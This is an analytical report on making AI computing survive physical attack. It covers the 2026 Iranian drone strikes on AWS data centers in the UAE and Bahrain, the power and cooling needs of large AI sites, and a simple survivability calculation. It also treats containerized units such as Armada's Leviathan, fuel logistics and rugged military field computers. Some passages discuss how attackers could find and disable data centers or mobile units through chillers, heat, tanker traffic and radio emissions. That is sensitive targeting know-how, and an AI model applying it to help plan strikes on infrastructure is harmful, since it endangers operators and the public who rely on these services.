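# Mobile, containerized, seaborne and orbital data centers as survivable compute

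## What it takes for computing to survive an attack

Survivable compute is computing capacity that can still do useful work after an attack on it or on something it depends on. Survivability matters for artificial intelligence because frontier models, the most capable of their time, depend on a small number of very large data centers that stand in the open at known addresses. Engineers have also put computers into shipping containers, onto the seabed, aboard barges and into orbit, mostly to save money, build faster or get cheap cooling. The fact that these systems work therefore doesn't show that they would survive an attack. Before 2026 there was little wartime evidence of how even an ordinary commercial data center would fare.

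### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. The same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for a joint US and Israeli campaign against it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense institute, describes the attacks as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

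The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers caused structural damage and disrupted power to the buildings. Fighting the fires did further harm because local fire departments shut off both the power supply and the generators, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage inside, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. About 60 AWS services in the region were disrupted. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the public had trouble with banking, payments and delivery apps.

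AWS had planned for the loss of a building by dividing each of its regions into "availability zones", which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networking, joined by fast connections. A customer who spreads work over two zones can keep running if one fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Losing both at once broke the standard recovery plans, as the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography explained in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

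Recovery went badly. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, Amazon gave up trying to restore anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and Amazon promised that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

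Most customers were running again long before that. They had restored backups in other AWS regions or copied out data they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Their services survived the loss of the site, and the data that was permanently lost had existed in only one place.

Iran has said little about its aims. The Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to learn what part such centers play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon says the strike there was only a near miss. Haranas noted that the Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published the Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which named Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia alongside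 AWS.

The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence functions, but Kahn found no public evidence showing whether the strikes affected any of that work. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the targeted buildings held military work. They still think Iran chose data centers deliberately, to scare investors away from the Gulf, impose costs on American companies, and make ordinary people feel the war when their payments stop working.

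*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give that rival dominance. The sabotage would range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The Gulf strikes support its premise that data centers are easy to hit. They provide little evidence about the motive, since Iran hit general-purpose cloud sites in the middle of a war, not a training project on the verge of a breakthrough. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, expects physical attacks to become more common as AI matters more, and not only in the Middle East.

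### What a data center needs in order to work

A data center is useful only while its chips have power, cooling and a network connection, and while somebody can repair what breaks, so an attacker can target any of these.

AI chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. A type common today holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on site, or both. Diesel generators usually provide backup power.

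Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water. The water then releases the heat outdoors, either in chillers that draw air over refrigerator coils or in towers where some of the water evaporates. A site with 100 megawatts of computing therefore needs outdoor equipment that can continuously shed at least 100 megawatts of heat. This equipment is a weak point because, as Winter-Levy observed, an attacker who knocks out some of the chillers can take a data center offline without touching the server halls.

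Repair, which is easier to overlook, requires spare transformers, chillers and chips, and crews who are safe while they work. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that in the first days after the Gulf strikes, Amazon could not tell customers when service would return because it first had to assess whether its operators could work safely.

How much an attack disrupts computing also depends on what the chips are doing. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Many thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and then exchange results before the next round can start, so they need very fast links and normally sit together. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick, and the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.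 In late 2025, Epoch AI expected that companies would mostly keep each training run at a single site for another two years, partly because linking several sites adds points of failure.

Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, is much easier than training to spread across distant sites. Each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and distance from the user adds little delay. A signal in optical fiber covers the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

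Losing one site out of ten would cut an inference service's capacity by roughly a tenth, but it would stop any training run at that site. The run could resume from a saved copy of the weights if a second site of similar size had room for it. The weights are easy to protect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### How large the biggest sites are

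Data center size is usually measured in IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it from satellite images, permits and company documents. It currently ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. About one in five of Epoch's estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

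The number of racks can be estimated from the number of chips, at 72 chips to a rack. Abilene has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each, and the first holds about 50,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is some 700 racks in the building and about 5,600 on the campus, if the other seven buildings match. In June, when Colossus 2 drew 946 megawatts, it held roughly 440,000 chips, or about 6,100 racks, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At the same ratio, its present power would support around 8,000 racks. Both sites average about 150 kilowatts per rack, including the rack's share of networking and other equipment, so one megawatt supports six or seven racks, with fewer than 500 chips.

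Much of the world's AI computing capacity is in a few places. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data hold perhaps half of it and have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, 28 percent of which is at the five largest. Capacity is also becoming more concentrated at the top. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A one-megawatt container or satellite has about a thousandth of the power of a leading site today, and would have less than one two-thousandth of Fairwater's planned power in 2028.

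### Ways to survive

The most obvious response is to harden the site. Data centers already have fences, guards and cameras, but only to stop intruders on the ground. After the strikes, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, raised the possibility of missile defense for data centers in the Gulf, and the UAE has considered building underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Earth and concrete would protect the chips but not the chillers and the substation, which have to stay at the surface or at least connect to it. Burying the chips would still be useful because they account for most of the cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. An attack might shut down a buried site, but the site might run again after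 repairs to its cooling and power.

Spare sites have the best record so far, since they saved most of Amazon's customers. Governments have used them too. RUSI cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and Estonia's "data embassy", a store of state data on servers abroad. But a spare site helps only if it has free capacity. A bank's payment system can move to a modest number of ordinary servers, while a displaced frontier training run would need another of the world's largest sites, which are already in use.

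The largest data centers are very hard to hide. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation make a site recognizable from above, and construction involves thousands of workers and public permits. After reading only that Amazon had built in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers at Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at a site the researchers already knew in Indiana. They used commercial images, and a state's intelligence service presumably has better ones. Some sites are harder to spot, including those that use Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Sites below 100 megawatts also often escape notice. Once somebody finds a building, however, the operator cannot hide it again, because the building stays in place.

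Movement is a remedy for that last problem. If a truck or a vessel leaves before the weapon arrives, the attacker has to find it again. But a node (one separately placed unit of computing, such as a container, a ship or a satellite) that moves has to bring its power and cooling along or reconnect to them at each stop. Distance protects a node by putting it where fewer weapons reach, on another continent, on the seabed or in orbit, but it usually makes the communication link longer and repair harder.

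### A simple measure of survivability

A rough calculation helps to compare such different systems. The capacity that an operator can expect to have left after an attack is

**number of nodes × capacity of each node × chance that each node survives and stays connected**

The last term covers both the node and its link, because remote users can't use an undamaged node that has lost its connection. It also depends on when the operator checks, because a node with three days of diesel may count on the first day but not on the fifth.

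The table applies the measure to one site of 1,000 megawatts and to 100 nodes of one megawatt. The chances are illustrative; no one has measured them.

| Arrangement | Chance that each survives and stays connected | Expected capacity left | Chance that nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 1,000 MW | 50% | 500 MW | 50% |
| One site of 1,000 MW | 5% | 50 MW | 95% |
| 100 separate nodes of 1 MW | 90% | 90 MW | practically zero |
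| 100 separate nodes of 1 MW | 50% | 50 MW | practically zero |
| 100 nodes of 1 MW that share one link, which has a 50% chance of surviving | 90% if the link holds | 45 MW | 50% |

Dispersal is a poor way to preserve a large amount of computing. The 100 nodes start with a tenth of the big site's power, so even with a 90 percent chance of survival, their expected surviving capacity is higher only if the big site's own chance is below 9 percent. Dispersal is much more reliable for preserving a small amount, as the last column shows. If an operator needs at least 35 megawatts to keep essential services running, and each site has a 50 percent chance of survival, the chance of having enough left is better than 99.9 percent with 100 separate nodes and 50 percent with the single site.

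Total surviving megawatts are also a better measure of capacity for inference than for training. Ninety surviving one-megawatt nodes can answer requests in parallel, but they cannot work as a 90-megawatt training site unless they can exchange data fast enough or use training methods that need little exchange.

A node's chance of survival also depends on how many nodes the attacker can find and afford to hit. If ten drones each destroy one node, 90 of the 100 remain. But a megawatt of AI computing costs about $38 million at Epoch AI's cost ratio, while common estimates put the price of a Shahed drone in the tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker who knew every location could therefore afford to send several drones to each node. Scattering the nodes achieves little against such an attacker unless the nodes are also hidden, mobile or out of range.

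The multiplication doesn't predict what survives when the nodes all depend on the same thing. In the table's last row, 100 nodes share one link that has an even chance of surviving. Half the time about 90 megawatts remain, and half the time none do, so the expected figure of 45 megawatts matches neither outcome. Doubling the number of nodes would double what remains if the link survives, but there would still be nothing left if it didn't. Losing a shared fuel depot has the same effect more slowly, as tanks run dry one after another. A shared control system may be worse, since an intruder who gets into the software that manages every node can stop them all without a physical attack.

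Amazon's zones show how easily this happens. Each had its own power, cooling and network, which protects well against fires and power cuts. If each zone had, say, a one percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of losing two or more out of three would be about three in 10,000. But all three were within range of the same drones, and the same enemy had a reason to hit each one. Network links can also fail together. Seventeen submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, as Kahn noted, so sites in different countries may rely on the same narrow stretch of water.

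Sites can also share a weakness if the same company owns them. The Tasnim target list included the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies. RUSI's analysts ask whether a country gains resilience by moving its critical services to an American cloud provider's sites abroad if the provider has become a target. An enemy with enough reach could target all of a company's sites, even if they are on three continents.

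## Data centers built in shipping containers

The simplest way to spread computing over many places is to build it in units that a truck can carry. For about 20 years, companies have sold modular data centers, assembled in factories and often fitted into standard shipping containers. Most customers wanted computing quickly or in places where nobody would put up a building. Whether a container is harder to destroy than a building depends on what has to travel with it and how often its owner moves it.

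### Earlier designs, and which are still on sale

In October 2006 the computer maker Sun Microsystems unveiled Project Blackbox, a 20-foot container with up to 250 servers inside. Sun's engineers had expected buyers to like its low running costs, but early customers cared more about having a working system within 30 to 90 days, according to Scientific American's *Data Center in a Box*. The owner had to supply a 600-amp power connection, a fiber-optic cable, a chiller and a pipe delivering 60 gallons of water a minute. The first customer was SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford, where a crane lifted the 23,340-pound (10.6-tonne) box off a truck and onto a concrete pad behind the computing building, according to Symmetry's *Computing center in a box*.

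Google had already privately built a larger project in 2005, a hall for 45 containers, each holding up to 1,160 servers and drawing 250 kilowatts. *Google Unveils Its Container Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reported these details when the company confirmed the project. The building had a capacity of 10 megawatts. Its cooling towers, power distribution equipment and generators stood in a yard outside, according to The Register (2009). Google used containers as a method of construction, and the finished data center was not mobile.

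Microsoft and Amazon later designed containers for use in the field. Microsoft's Azure Modular Datacenter, launched in 2020, was a 40-foot container with six racks and its own climate control, according to InfoQ (2020). Microsoft listed mobile command centers and military missions among its uses. The unit could switch to a satellite connection if its main link failed, or run with no connection. In 2023, Amazon launched the AWS Modular Data Center for the US Department of Defense. It can travel by ship, rail, truck or military cargo aircraft. AWS said at the launch that customers could fill it with either Outposts racks, which need a network connection, or Snowball Edge devices, which can run a smaller set of services without one.

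Only some of these are still for sale. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and no longer sells the Blackbox. Microsoft offered its container to US government agencies, but its present status is unclear. Microsoft now also supplies its Azure Local software for containers made by another firm, Armada. AWS still advertises its container to the US military. However, AWS (2025) listed Snowball Edge among the services it was winding down, apparently in the group it calls "maintenance". InfoQ (2025) reported that new customers could not buy services in that group after November 7, 2025. Existing customers can keep using them. A new customer would probably have to use Outposts, and so lose the ability to work through a network outage, which matters most in a war.

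### Armada's Galleon and Leviathan

Armada, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, makes Galleons, the most prominent current range of containers for AI. The smallest is the size of a suitcase. The Cruiser is a 20-foot container with three racks, and the Triton is a 40-foot container with five, according to Armada's *Galleon. Edge Computing, Redefined*. A Cruiser fits into a C-130, the standard Western military transport aircraft.

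The largest Galleon, Leviathan, is the one meant for large AI models. Armada's *Leviathan Deploys Megawatt-Scale SI, Without Building a Traditional Data Center* (SI here means AI) gives these specifications:

| Feature | One Leviathan |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 576 Nvidia GB300s, in 8 racks of 72 |
| IT power | up to 1.77 MW |
| Cooling capacity | 2.2 MW, released to the air by chillers, one of them a spare |
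| Ground area | 36.3 × 13.6 meters |
| Setup time | 12 weeks once the site is ready |
| What the site must supply | prepared land, utility power at 480 volts, a network connection |

The power figure is a maximum that allows 200 kilowatts for each of the eight computing racks and 42.5 kilowatts for each of four networking racks, for a total of 1.77 megawatts. At about 120 kilowatts per rack, the computing racks would draw a little under one megawatt. The higher limit leaves room for hotter chips, and Armada says the unit can support the next three generations of Nvidia hardware.

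Armada groups the Leviathan with its containers, but each one covers as much ground as sixteen 40-foot containers. The computers need only a small part of that space. UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a module that the university's engineers are designing to hold up to 1.5 megawatts of computing in two coupled 20-foot containers. Chillers, electrical equipment and access space therefore probably take up most of a Leviathan.

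Armada does not advertise a weight or price. Racks of this type weigh roughly 1.4 tonnes each, so the eight computing racks alone would weigh about as much as Sun's whole Blackbox. The servers and network for eight racks would cost about $30 million at the cost ratio Epoch AI uses for large data centers.

Eight Leviathans can form a cluster of 4,608 chips, and Armada offers groups of 29 for customers who want 50 megawatts. It also sells a larger unit, the 10-megawatt Orion, which has 2,880 chips in 40 racks, according to w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*. For training, the operator would put the containers side by side, which would again give an attacker a single target.

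In November 2026 Armada and its manufacturing partner, Johnson Controls, began continuous production in Dublin. The first Leviathan was bound for Fossefall, a Norwegian company that had ordered five, all due by the first quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Armada and Johnson Controls Start Continuous Data Center Production in Dublin* reported a target of at least 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027, though the companies didn't say how they measure it. If that means IT power, a full year's output would equal about 40 percent of Colossus 2's power.

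### What has to travel with the container

Armada advertises Galleons as free of "grid dependency", and SiliconANGLE (2025) described them as able to use whatever local power is available, but they still need a power source. Leviathan comes with batteries that bridge short interruptions, but Armada's list of what it delivers includes no generator. At launch, the company proposed placing the units where power plants had spare electricity (Plautz, 2025, *These data centers can 'plug and play' into power plants*). That makes commercial sense, but it ties the computers to a power plant, which an enemy may want to attack anyway. An operator who wants to keep running without the grid has to bring generators and keep them fueled.

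Containerized data centers need outdoor equipment to release their heat. Leviathan's sealed liquid loop does not need a water supply, whereas Sun's container needed a lot of water, but Leviathan's chillers must stand where air can flow through them. Armada says that Galleons have bulletproof exteriors. Steel that stops a rifle bullet would do little against a drone with a warhead of about 40 kilograms, and the chillers would still be exposed.

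A container can connect to the network by fiber or radio. Armada builds in support for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a satellite link is enough for answering written requests. A model that writes 100 words a second produces only about 600 bytes a second, so a connection of around five megabits per second could carry answers to 1,000 people at once. Training across several containers requires much more bandwidth. Network links inside a Leviathan run at 800 gigabits per second, far faster than any ordinary satellite terminal. If every container relied on Starlink, an outage could also cut them all off at once.

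Armada's management software creates another weakness because it lets an operator control many Galleons from a single interface. Customers can have the Cruiser and the Triton set up with no connection to outside networks, which keeps out remote intruders but means only people on site can use the computers.

Spare parts and skilled people are easy to overlook when planning. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a Leviathan's 576 chips would have a fault about every four days. Many faults need only a restart, but some need a new part and a technician to fit it. Moving a container also adds wear. Sun put shock absorbers under its racks to protect against rough landings, and Google worried that the couplings on its water lines would leak. Google's couplings held up well, but its containers stayed in place. A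 traveling unit's crew would have to disconnect and refill parts of the cooling system at each stop.

### Containers, fuel and truckloads

Eight racks at 120 kilowatts each draw about one megawatt, so a gigawatt would supply roughly 8,000 racks, or 1,000 one-megawatt containers. Each container would have to hold eight racks, compared with five in a Triton. The container count excludes power and cooling equipment.

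To estimate the rest, suppose that each megawatt of computing needs eight truckloads: one for the racks, two for cooling, one for switchgear and batteries, two for generators (one of them a spare), one for fuel, and one for spare parts and the crew's equipment. The true number could be twice as high, given how much ground a Leviathan takes up even without generators.

The fuel a container data center needs depends on its total power use, including cooling. Google's container hall used 1.25 watts for every watt that reached its servers. At that ratio, a megawatt of computing uses 30,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 8,100 liters a day for this load. A road tanker carries around 30,000 liters, enough for a little under four days.

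| IT power | Racks | Truckloads to move it once | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | about 8 | about 8 | 8,100 liters | one every four days |
| 10 MW | about 80 | about 80 | 81,000 liters | about 3 a day |
| 100 MW | about 800 | about 800 | 810,000 liters | 27 a day |
| 1,000 MW | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | 8.1 million liters | 270 a day |

An ordinary fuel supplier can easily deliver enough diesel to generate one megawatt. Ten megawatts requires a dependable supply line, and a hundred requires a tanker almost every hour, probably in a country whose army and hospitals need the same diesel. A hundred dispersed one-megawatt units burn as much fuel as one 100-megawatt site, and drivers have to deliver it to a hundred places. Armies have looked into very small nuclear reactors partly to avoid depending on fuel deliveries.

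Large computing sites that generate their own power therefore tend to use pipeline gas. The best-known case is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which the company, now SpaceXAI, opened in a former factory in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, many of them on trailers. By April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines because of their pollution, had counted 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts.

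Trailer-mounted generators can thus produce as much power as a large power plant. Colossus was still not mobile, because its computers sat in a building and its turbines drew gas from a pipe. Local officials at first treated the trailers as temporary equipment, which needed no air permit if it stayed for less than 364 days. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit to run 15 turbines at the site. The trailers helped xAI start sooner, but they stayed in the same place for months, where an attacker could have found them.

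### Transportable and mobile

A transportable data center is moved to a site and stays there, while a mobile one moves so often that an attacker's information about its location is out of date by the time a weapon arrives. Nearly all commercial container data centers are transportable, including those their makers call mobile.

The shortest setup time Armada has published is six days, which it reported for a Triton that an allied country's defense organization deployed. If each move took such a unit out of service for six days and it then worked for seven, it would run 54 percent of the time. If an attacker found it at a random moment during those seven days and struck one day later, the unit would have left in only one case out of seven.

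Shorter stays protect the unit better but leave less time for computing. With two-day stays, the unit would escape half of such strikes but run only a quarter of the time. An operator who needed ten megawatts continuously would have to own 40, which would cost about $1.5 billion by Epoch AI's ratio, compared with $380 million for ten. A trained crew with purpose-built equipment could probably move the unit in much less than six days. If a move took one day, a unit with two-day stays would run two-thirds of the time.

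These figures favor the defender because they assume a full day between finding a target and hitting it. A Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometers an hour and would cover 500 kilometers in under three hours. Even a Cruiser would be hard to shut down, disconnect and drive away in that time, and a Leviathan, which takes 12 weeks to set up, was not designed to move that quickly.

An operator can also move transportable units out of range before an expected attack, or use them to replace capacity that an attack has destroyed. Armada says its units take 12 weeks, compared with 18 to 24 months for a conventional building. Amazon was still repairing its sites in the UAE more than six months after the Gulf strikes. A company with spare containers in a safe country could have restored some computing sooner if it had found a site with power. But it would have to keep about $30 million of chips per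 unit idle in storage, where they lose value every year, or use them elsewhere and disrupt that work when it recalled them.

### How an attacker could find a unit

Heat is the hardest sign to hide. Almost all the energy in the fuel becomes heat, which leaves through the generator's exhaust and cooling system or, after passing through the chips, through the chillers. A one-megawatt unit burning 8,100 liters of diesel a day gives off about 3.4 megawatts of heat around the clock. In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center used thermal images from a hired plane to show that 33 of xAI's 35 turbines were running, but the site's location was already known. Searching a whole country for one warm container would be much harder, though it would be easier in an empty desert than in an industrial district, where factories and cold stores also give off heat.

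Frequent fuel deliveries can reveal a unit. Twenty-seven tankers a day would stand out in satellite images and in the fuel company's records, while one every four days would look like the supply of any farm or building site. Someone watching a depot could also follow the trucks to each unit. The tankers are targets too, and much easier to destroy than the computers.

Fiber is harder to spot from the air once its trench is filled in, but permits and the network operator's maps record its route. A unit that relies on fiber can also move only between places that already have it. A satellite terminal avoids both problems but emits radio signals that an enemy might detect. Microsoft shielded its container against radio leakage, which would contain stray signals from the servers but not the antenna's transmissions.

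Publicity may be the easiest way to learn where a containerized data center is. Armada and its customer announced that the first Leviathan was going to Norway, and companies that sell computing want buyers to know what they have.

These signs favor a unit that looks ordinary over one that keeps moving. A container behind a working factory can use the factory's grid connection and fiber, needs no regular fuel deliveries, and gives off heat where people expect it. Armada already recommends former industrial sites, for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's researchers often miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and a one-megawatt unit is far smaller. But a stationary unit has no protection once an informer or an intruder in the company's network learns its address. It also loses power when the local grid fails, unless the owner keeps a backup generator. Moving the unit occasionally, before anyone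 has reason to look for it, might protect it better than moving it during an attack.

### Deployments since the Gulf strikes

No publicly known deployment of a commercial container data center since March 2026 has had resilience to attack as its stated purpose. The closest case is the arrangement between Microsoft and Armada, which Armada (2026) announced on March 31, a month after the first strikes. It puts Microsoft's cloud software into Galleons so that governments and companies can run AI models with no outside connection. Microsoft described it as suitable for "contested" environments but did not mention the Gulf. It focused mainly on legal control over data and poor connections at remote sites.

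Other customers had different reasons. Fossefall's chief executive cited Europe's need for more computing. WinDC, an Australian company, chose Armada's units so that it could use renewable electricity that the national grid can't absorb. The allied defense organization that fielded a Triton in six days may well have been concerned about enemy attack, but Armada presented the case as an example of fast deployment.

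Some people argue for dispersing data centers because they could be attacked. In *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don't help*, Wolde-Lule called for smaller sites spread closer to users, arguing that backup plans like Amazon's availability zones fail against a deliberate enemy. Wolde-Lule is a director of Prism Power Group, which supplies power equipment and could gain if such sites were built.

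## Military computers near the front line

Armies have a stronger reason than companies to keep their computers moving, because a military headquarters follows its troops and expects the enemy to shoot at it. A commercial container usually stays where it is delivered. Officers use the term "tactical edge" for computing that forces carry with them or keep close behind them. Forces keep these computers nearby because it is hard to rely on a distant data center near a front line, where the enemy jams radio links and cuts cables, and the links that still work are often slow.

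### Why headquarters had to shrink

A commander and staff direct a unit from a command post. Traditional posts, with their tents, trucks, generators and antennas, were easy to see from the air and emitted many radio signals. In 2022 Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian command posts around Kherson. Russian troops west of the Dnipro River lost much of their ability to plan and coordinate, which helped Ukraine drive them out. Ukrainian attacks on command posts also killed Lieutenant General Yakov Rezantsev, commander of Russia's 49th Combined Arms Army.

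Russia also hunts Ukrainian command posts, often by tracing their radio signals. Two or more receivers each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. Ukrainian posts are usually two to ten kilometers behind the front, according to Armada International, a defense magazine unconnected to the container maker. Anecdotal evidence from Ukraine suggests that Russian gunners can aim at a post within minutes of locating its signal. In August 2026, US Army officers just back from supporting Ukraine warned that an enemy can detect and target virtually every emission within minutes, DefenseScoop reported.

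Ukraine's Territorial Defense Forces wrote a manual on how battalion command posts can avoid detection, and Ullrich and Moriarty (2024), in *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces*, passed its advice on to American units. One response to the threat of detection is to split a headquarters into small groups that move often and work together over a network. Satellite links and the habit of remote work have made this practical. However, an article in War on the Rocks argues that posts that move often and depend heavily on networks remain very vulnerable, because Russian or Ukrainian drones are likely to spot even a single truck near the front. Moving used to protect vehicles from unguided artillery, but drones can follow them.

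A headquarters split across ten sites needs a computer at each site or a link from each site to a computer elsewhere. Local computers let staff look up maps, sort reports and run AI models without transmitting. A post that transmits less is harder to find, so carrying a computer can improve a unit's chance of survival even when the unit is stationary.

### How Ukraine moved its government's data

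Ukraine protected its government's records differently, by moving them out of the country. Ukrainian law had required most government data to stay on servers in Ukraine until parliament changed it about a week before Russia invaded. On February 24, 2022, the day of the invasion, an AWS executive met Ukraine's ambassador in London to discuss what to move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022).

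Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reported that AWS sent three Snowballs, its rugged portable storage computers, from Dublin. They were in Kyiv on the third day of the war. Amazon eventually helped ministries and companies move more than 10 petabytes, according to Panfilovych in *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*. Three Snowballs hold only a few hundred terabytes in total, so most of the data must have left over networks or in later shipments.

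The Snowballs preserved Ukraine's data but not its computing capacity. They carried copies of the data to Amazon's cloud, where data centers outside Ukraine already had the servers to use them. Ukraine's digital minister said that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". This was true for Ukraine because Russia did not attack the countries that held the data, but Iranian drones later destroyed part of Amazon's cloud in the Gulf.

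### From a rugged server to a container

The smallest field systems are single computers, such as the ATMOS-2, which Core Systems designed for dispersed command posts and mobile operations centers. It weighs 14 pounds (6.4 kilograms) and has up to 144 processor cores, two terabytes of memory, an Nvidia graphics card for AI and a built-in backup battery, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Mil-spec edge rugged computer for command posts and artificial intelligence* (2025).

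Dell's *No Cloud Required* describes a setup in which people in the field use rugged laptops to send questions to the GB10, a small desktop computer at the base. The GB10 has 128 gigabytes of memory and runs a model with 70 billion weights. The laptops can withstand drops, dust and temperatures of 63°C, but their graphics chips are modest, so they need a link to the base to use the model. A model of this size can translate, summarize reports and answer questions, but it is many times smaller than the largest open-weight models, which would not fit in the GB10's memory.

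Google sells the US military a larger box that works with no outside connection. It weighs about 100 pounds (45 kilograms), so two people can carry it, but Google Cloud says it does not operate while being moved. It runs ordinary programs as well as Google's AI services. In July 2025 the US Air Force tried the appliance in Guam during Mobility Guardian, a large exercise for transport aircraft. Airmen used it for work classified up to Secret, according to Google Cloud (2025). Airforce Technology reported seven uses, including translation and reading text from images. These are light tasks for a modern AI model, and Guam was a much easier place to work than a command post under fire.

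Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, offers a family of field computers called Menace. The smallest, Menace-T, comes in two cases. One person can set it up in minutes, and it can run AI models locally, according to Design & Development Today's *Anduril Introduces Compact, Field-Deployable C4 System*. Anduril built Menace-X to go into a vehicle and to be used where communications are poor or the enemy blocks them (Anduril, 2024).

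Menace-I is a shipping container with its own power supply, climate control, computers and communications. On August 11, 2025, US Marines carried one beneath a CH-53K, their largest helicopter, according to *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale Processing to the Warfighter at the Tactical Edge* (2025), published by the manufacturer, Anduril. The flight showed that a helicopter can take the container to a place without roads, but not how well the computers work after repeated trips. Anduril (2025) also says the Marines used Menace systems in an exercise called Steel Knight to plan missions and combine sensor data at disconnected sites.

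### What happened in the US Army's trials

The US Army has tested field computing on a much larger scale in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a program to put the information a commander needs into one system. NGC2 has four layers: communication links, computing hardware, shared data and applications. Vehicles called hubs carry the computers. Other vehicles, called spokes, connect to a hub and use the programs that run on it, so the spokes can keep working if the hub loses its link to the cloud. The links include private 5G networks, satellite terminals such as Starlink, and the MPU5, a radio that carries voice, data and video.

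The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested a version by Anduril and its partners in a series of exercises that grew in size:

| Exercise | What the Army tried |
|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 1, 2025 | computing only in the field |
| Ivy Sting 2, 2025 | computing in the field and the cloud at the same time |
| Ivy Sting 4, early 2026 | more than two weeks in the field, including work against jammers |
| Ivy Sting 5, spring 2026 | a data network three times as large |
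| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | two brigades, a live opposing force, cyber and electronic attacks |
| Project Convergence Capstone 6, July 2026 | about 10,000 soldiers for 10 days in the Mojave Desert |

Anduril's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) reported that data from a drone and a radar reached both the command posts and the cloud. Anduril (2026) reported that the number of tasks soldiers performed with the system had grown to more than 50 by the fourth exercise. This count shows how widely soldiers used the system, but it doesn't measure whether the system would survive an attack.

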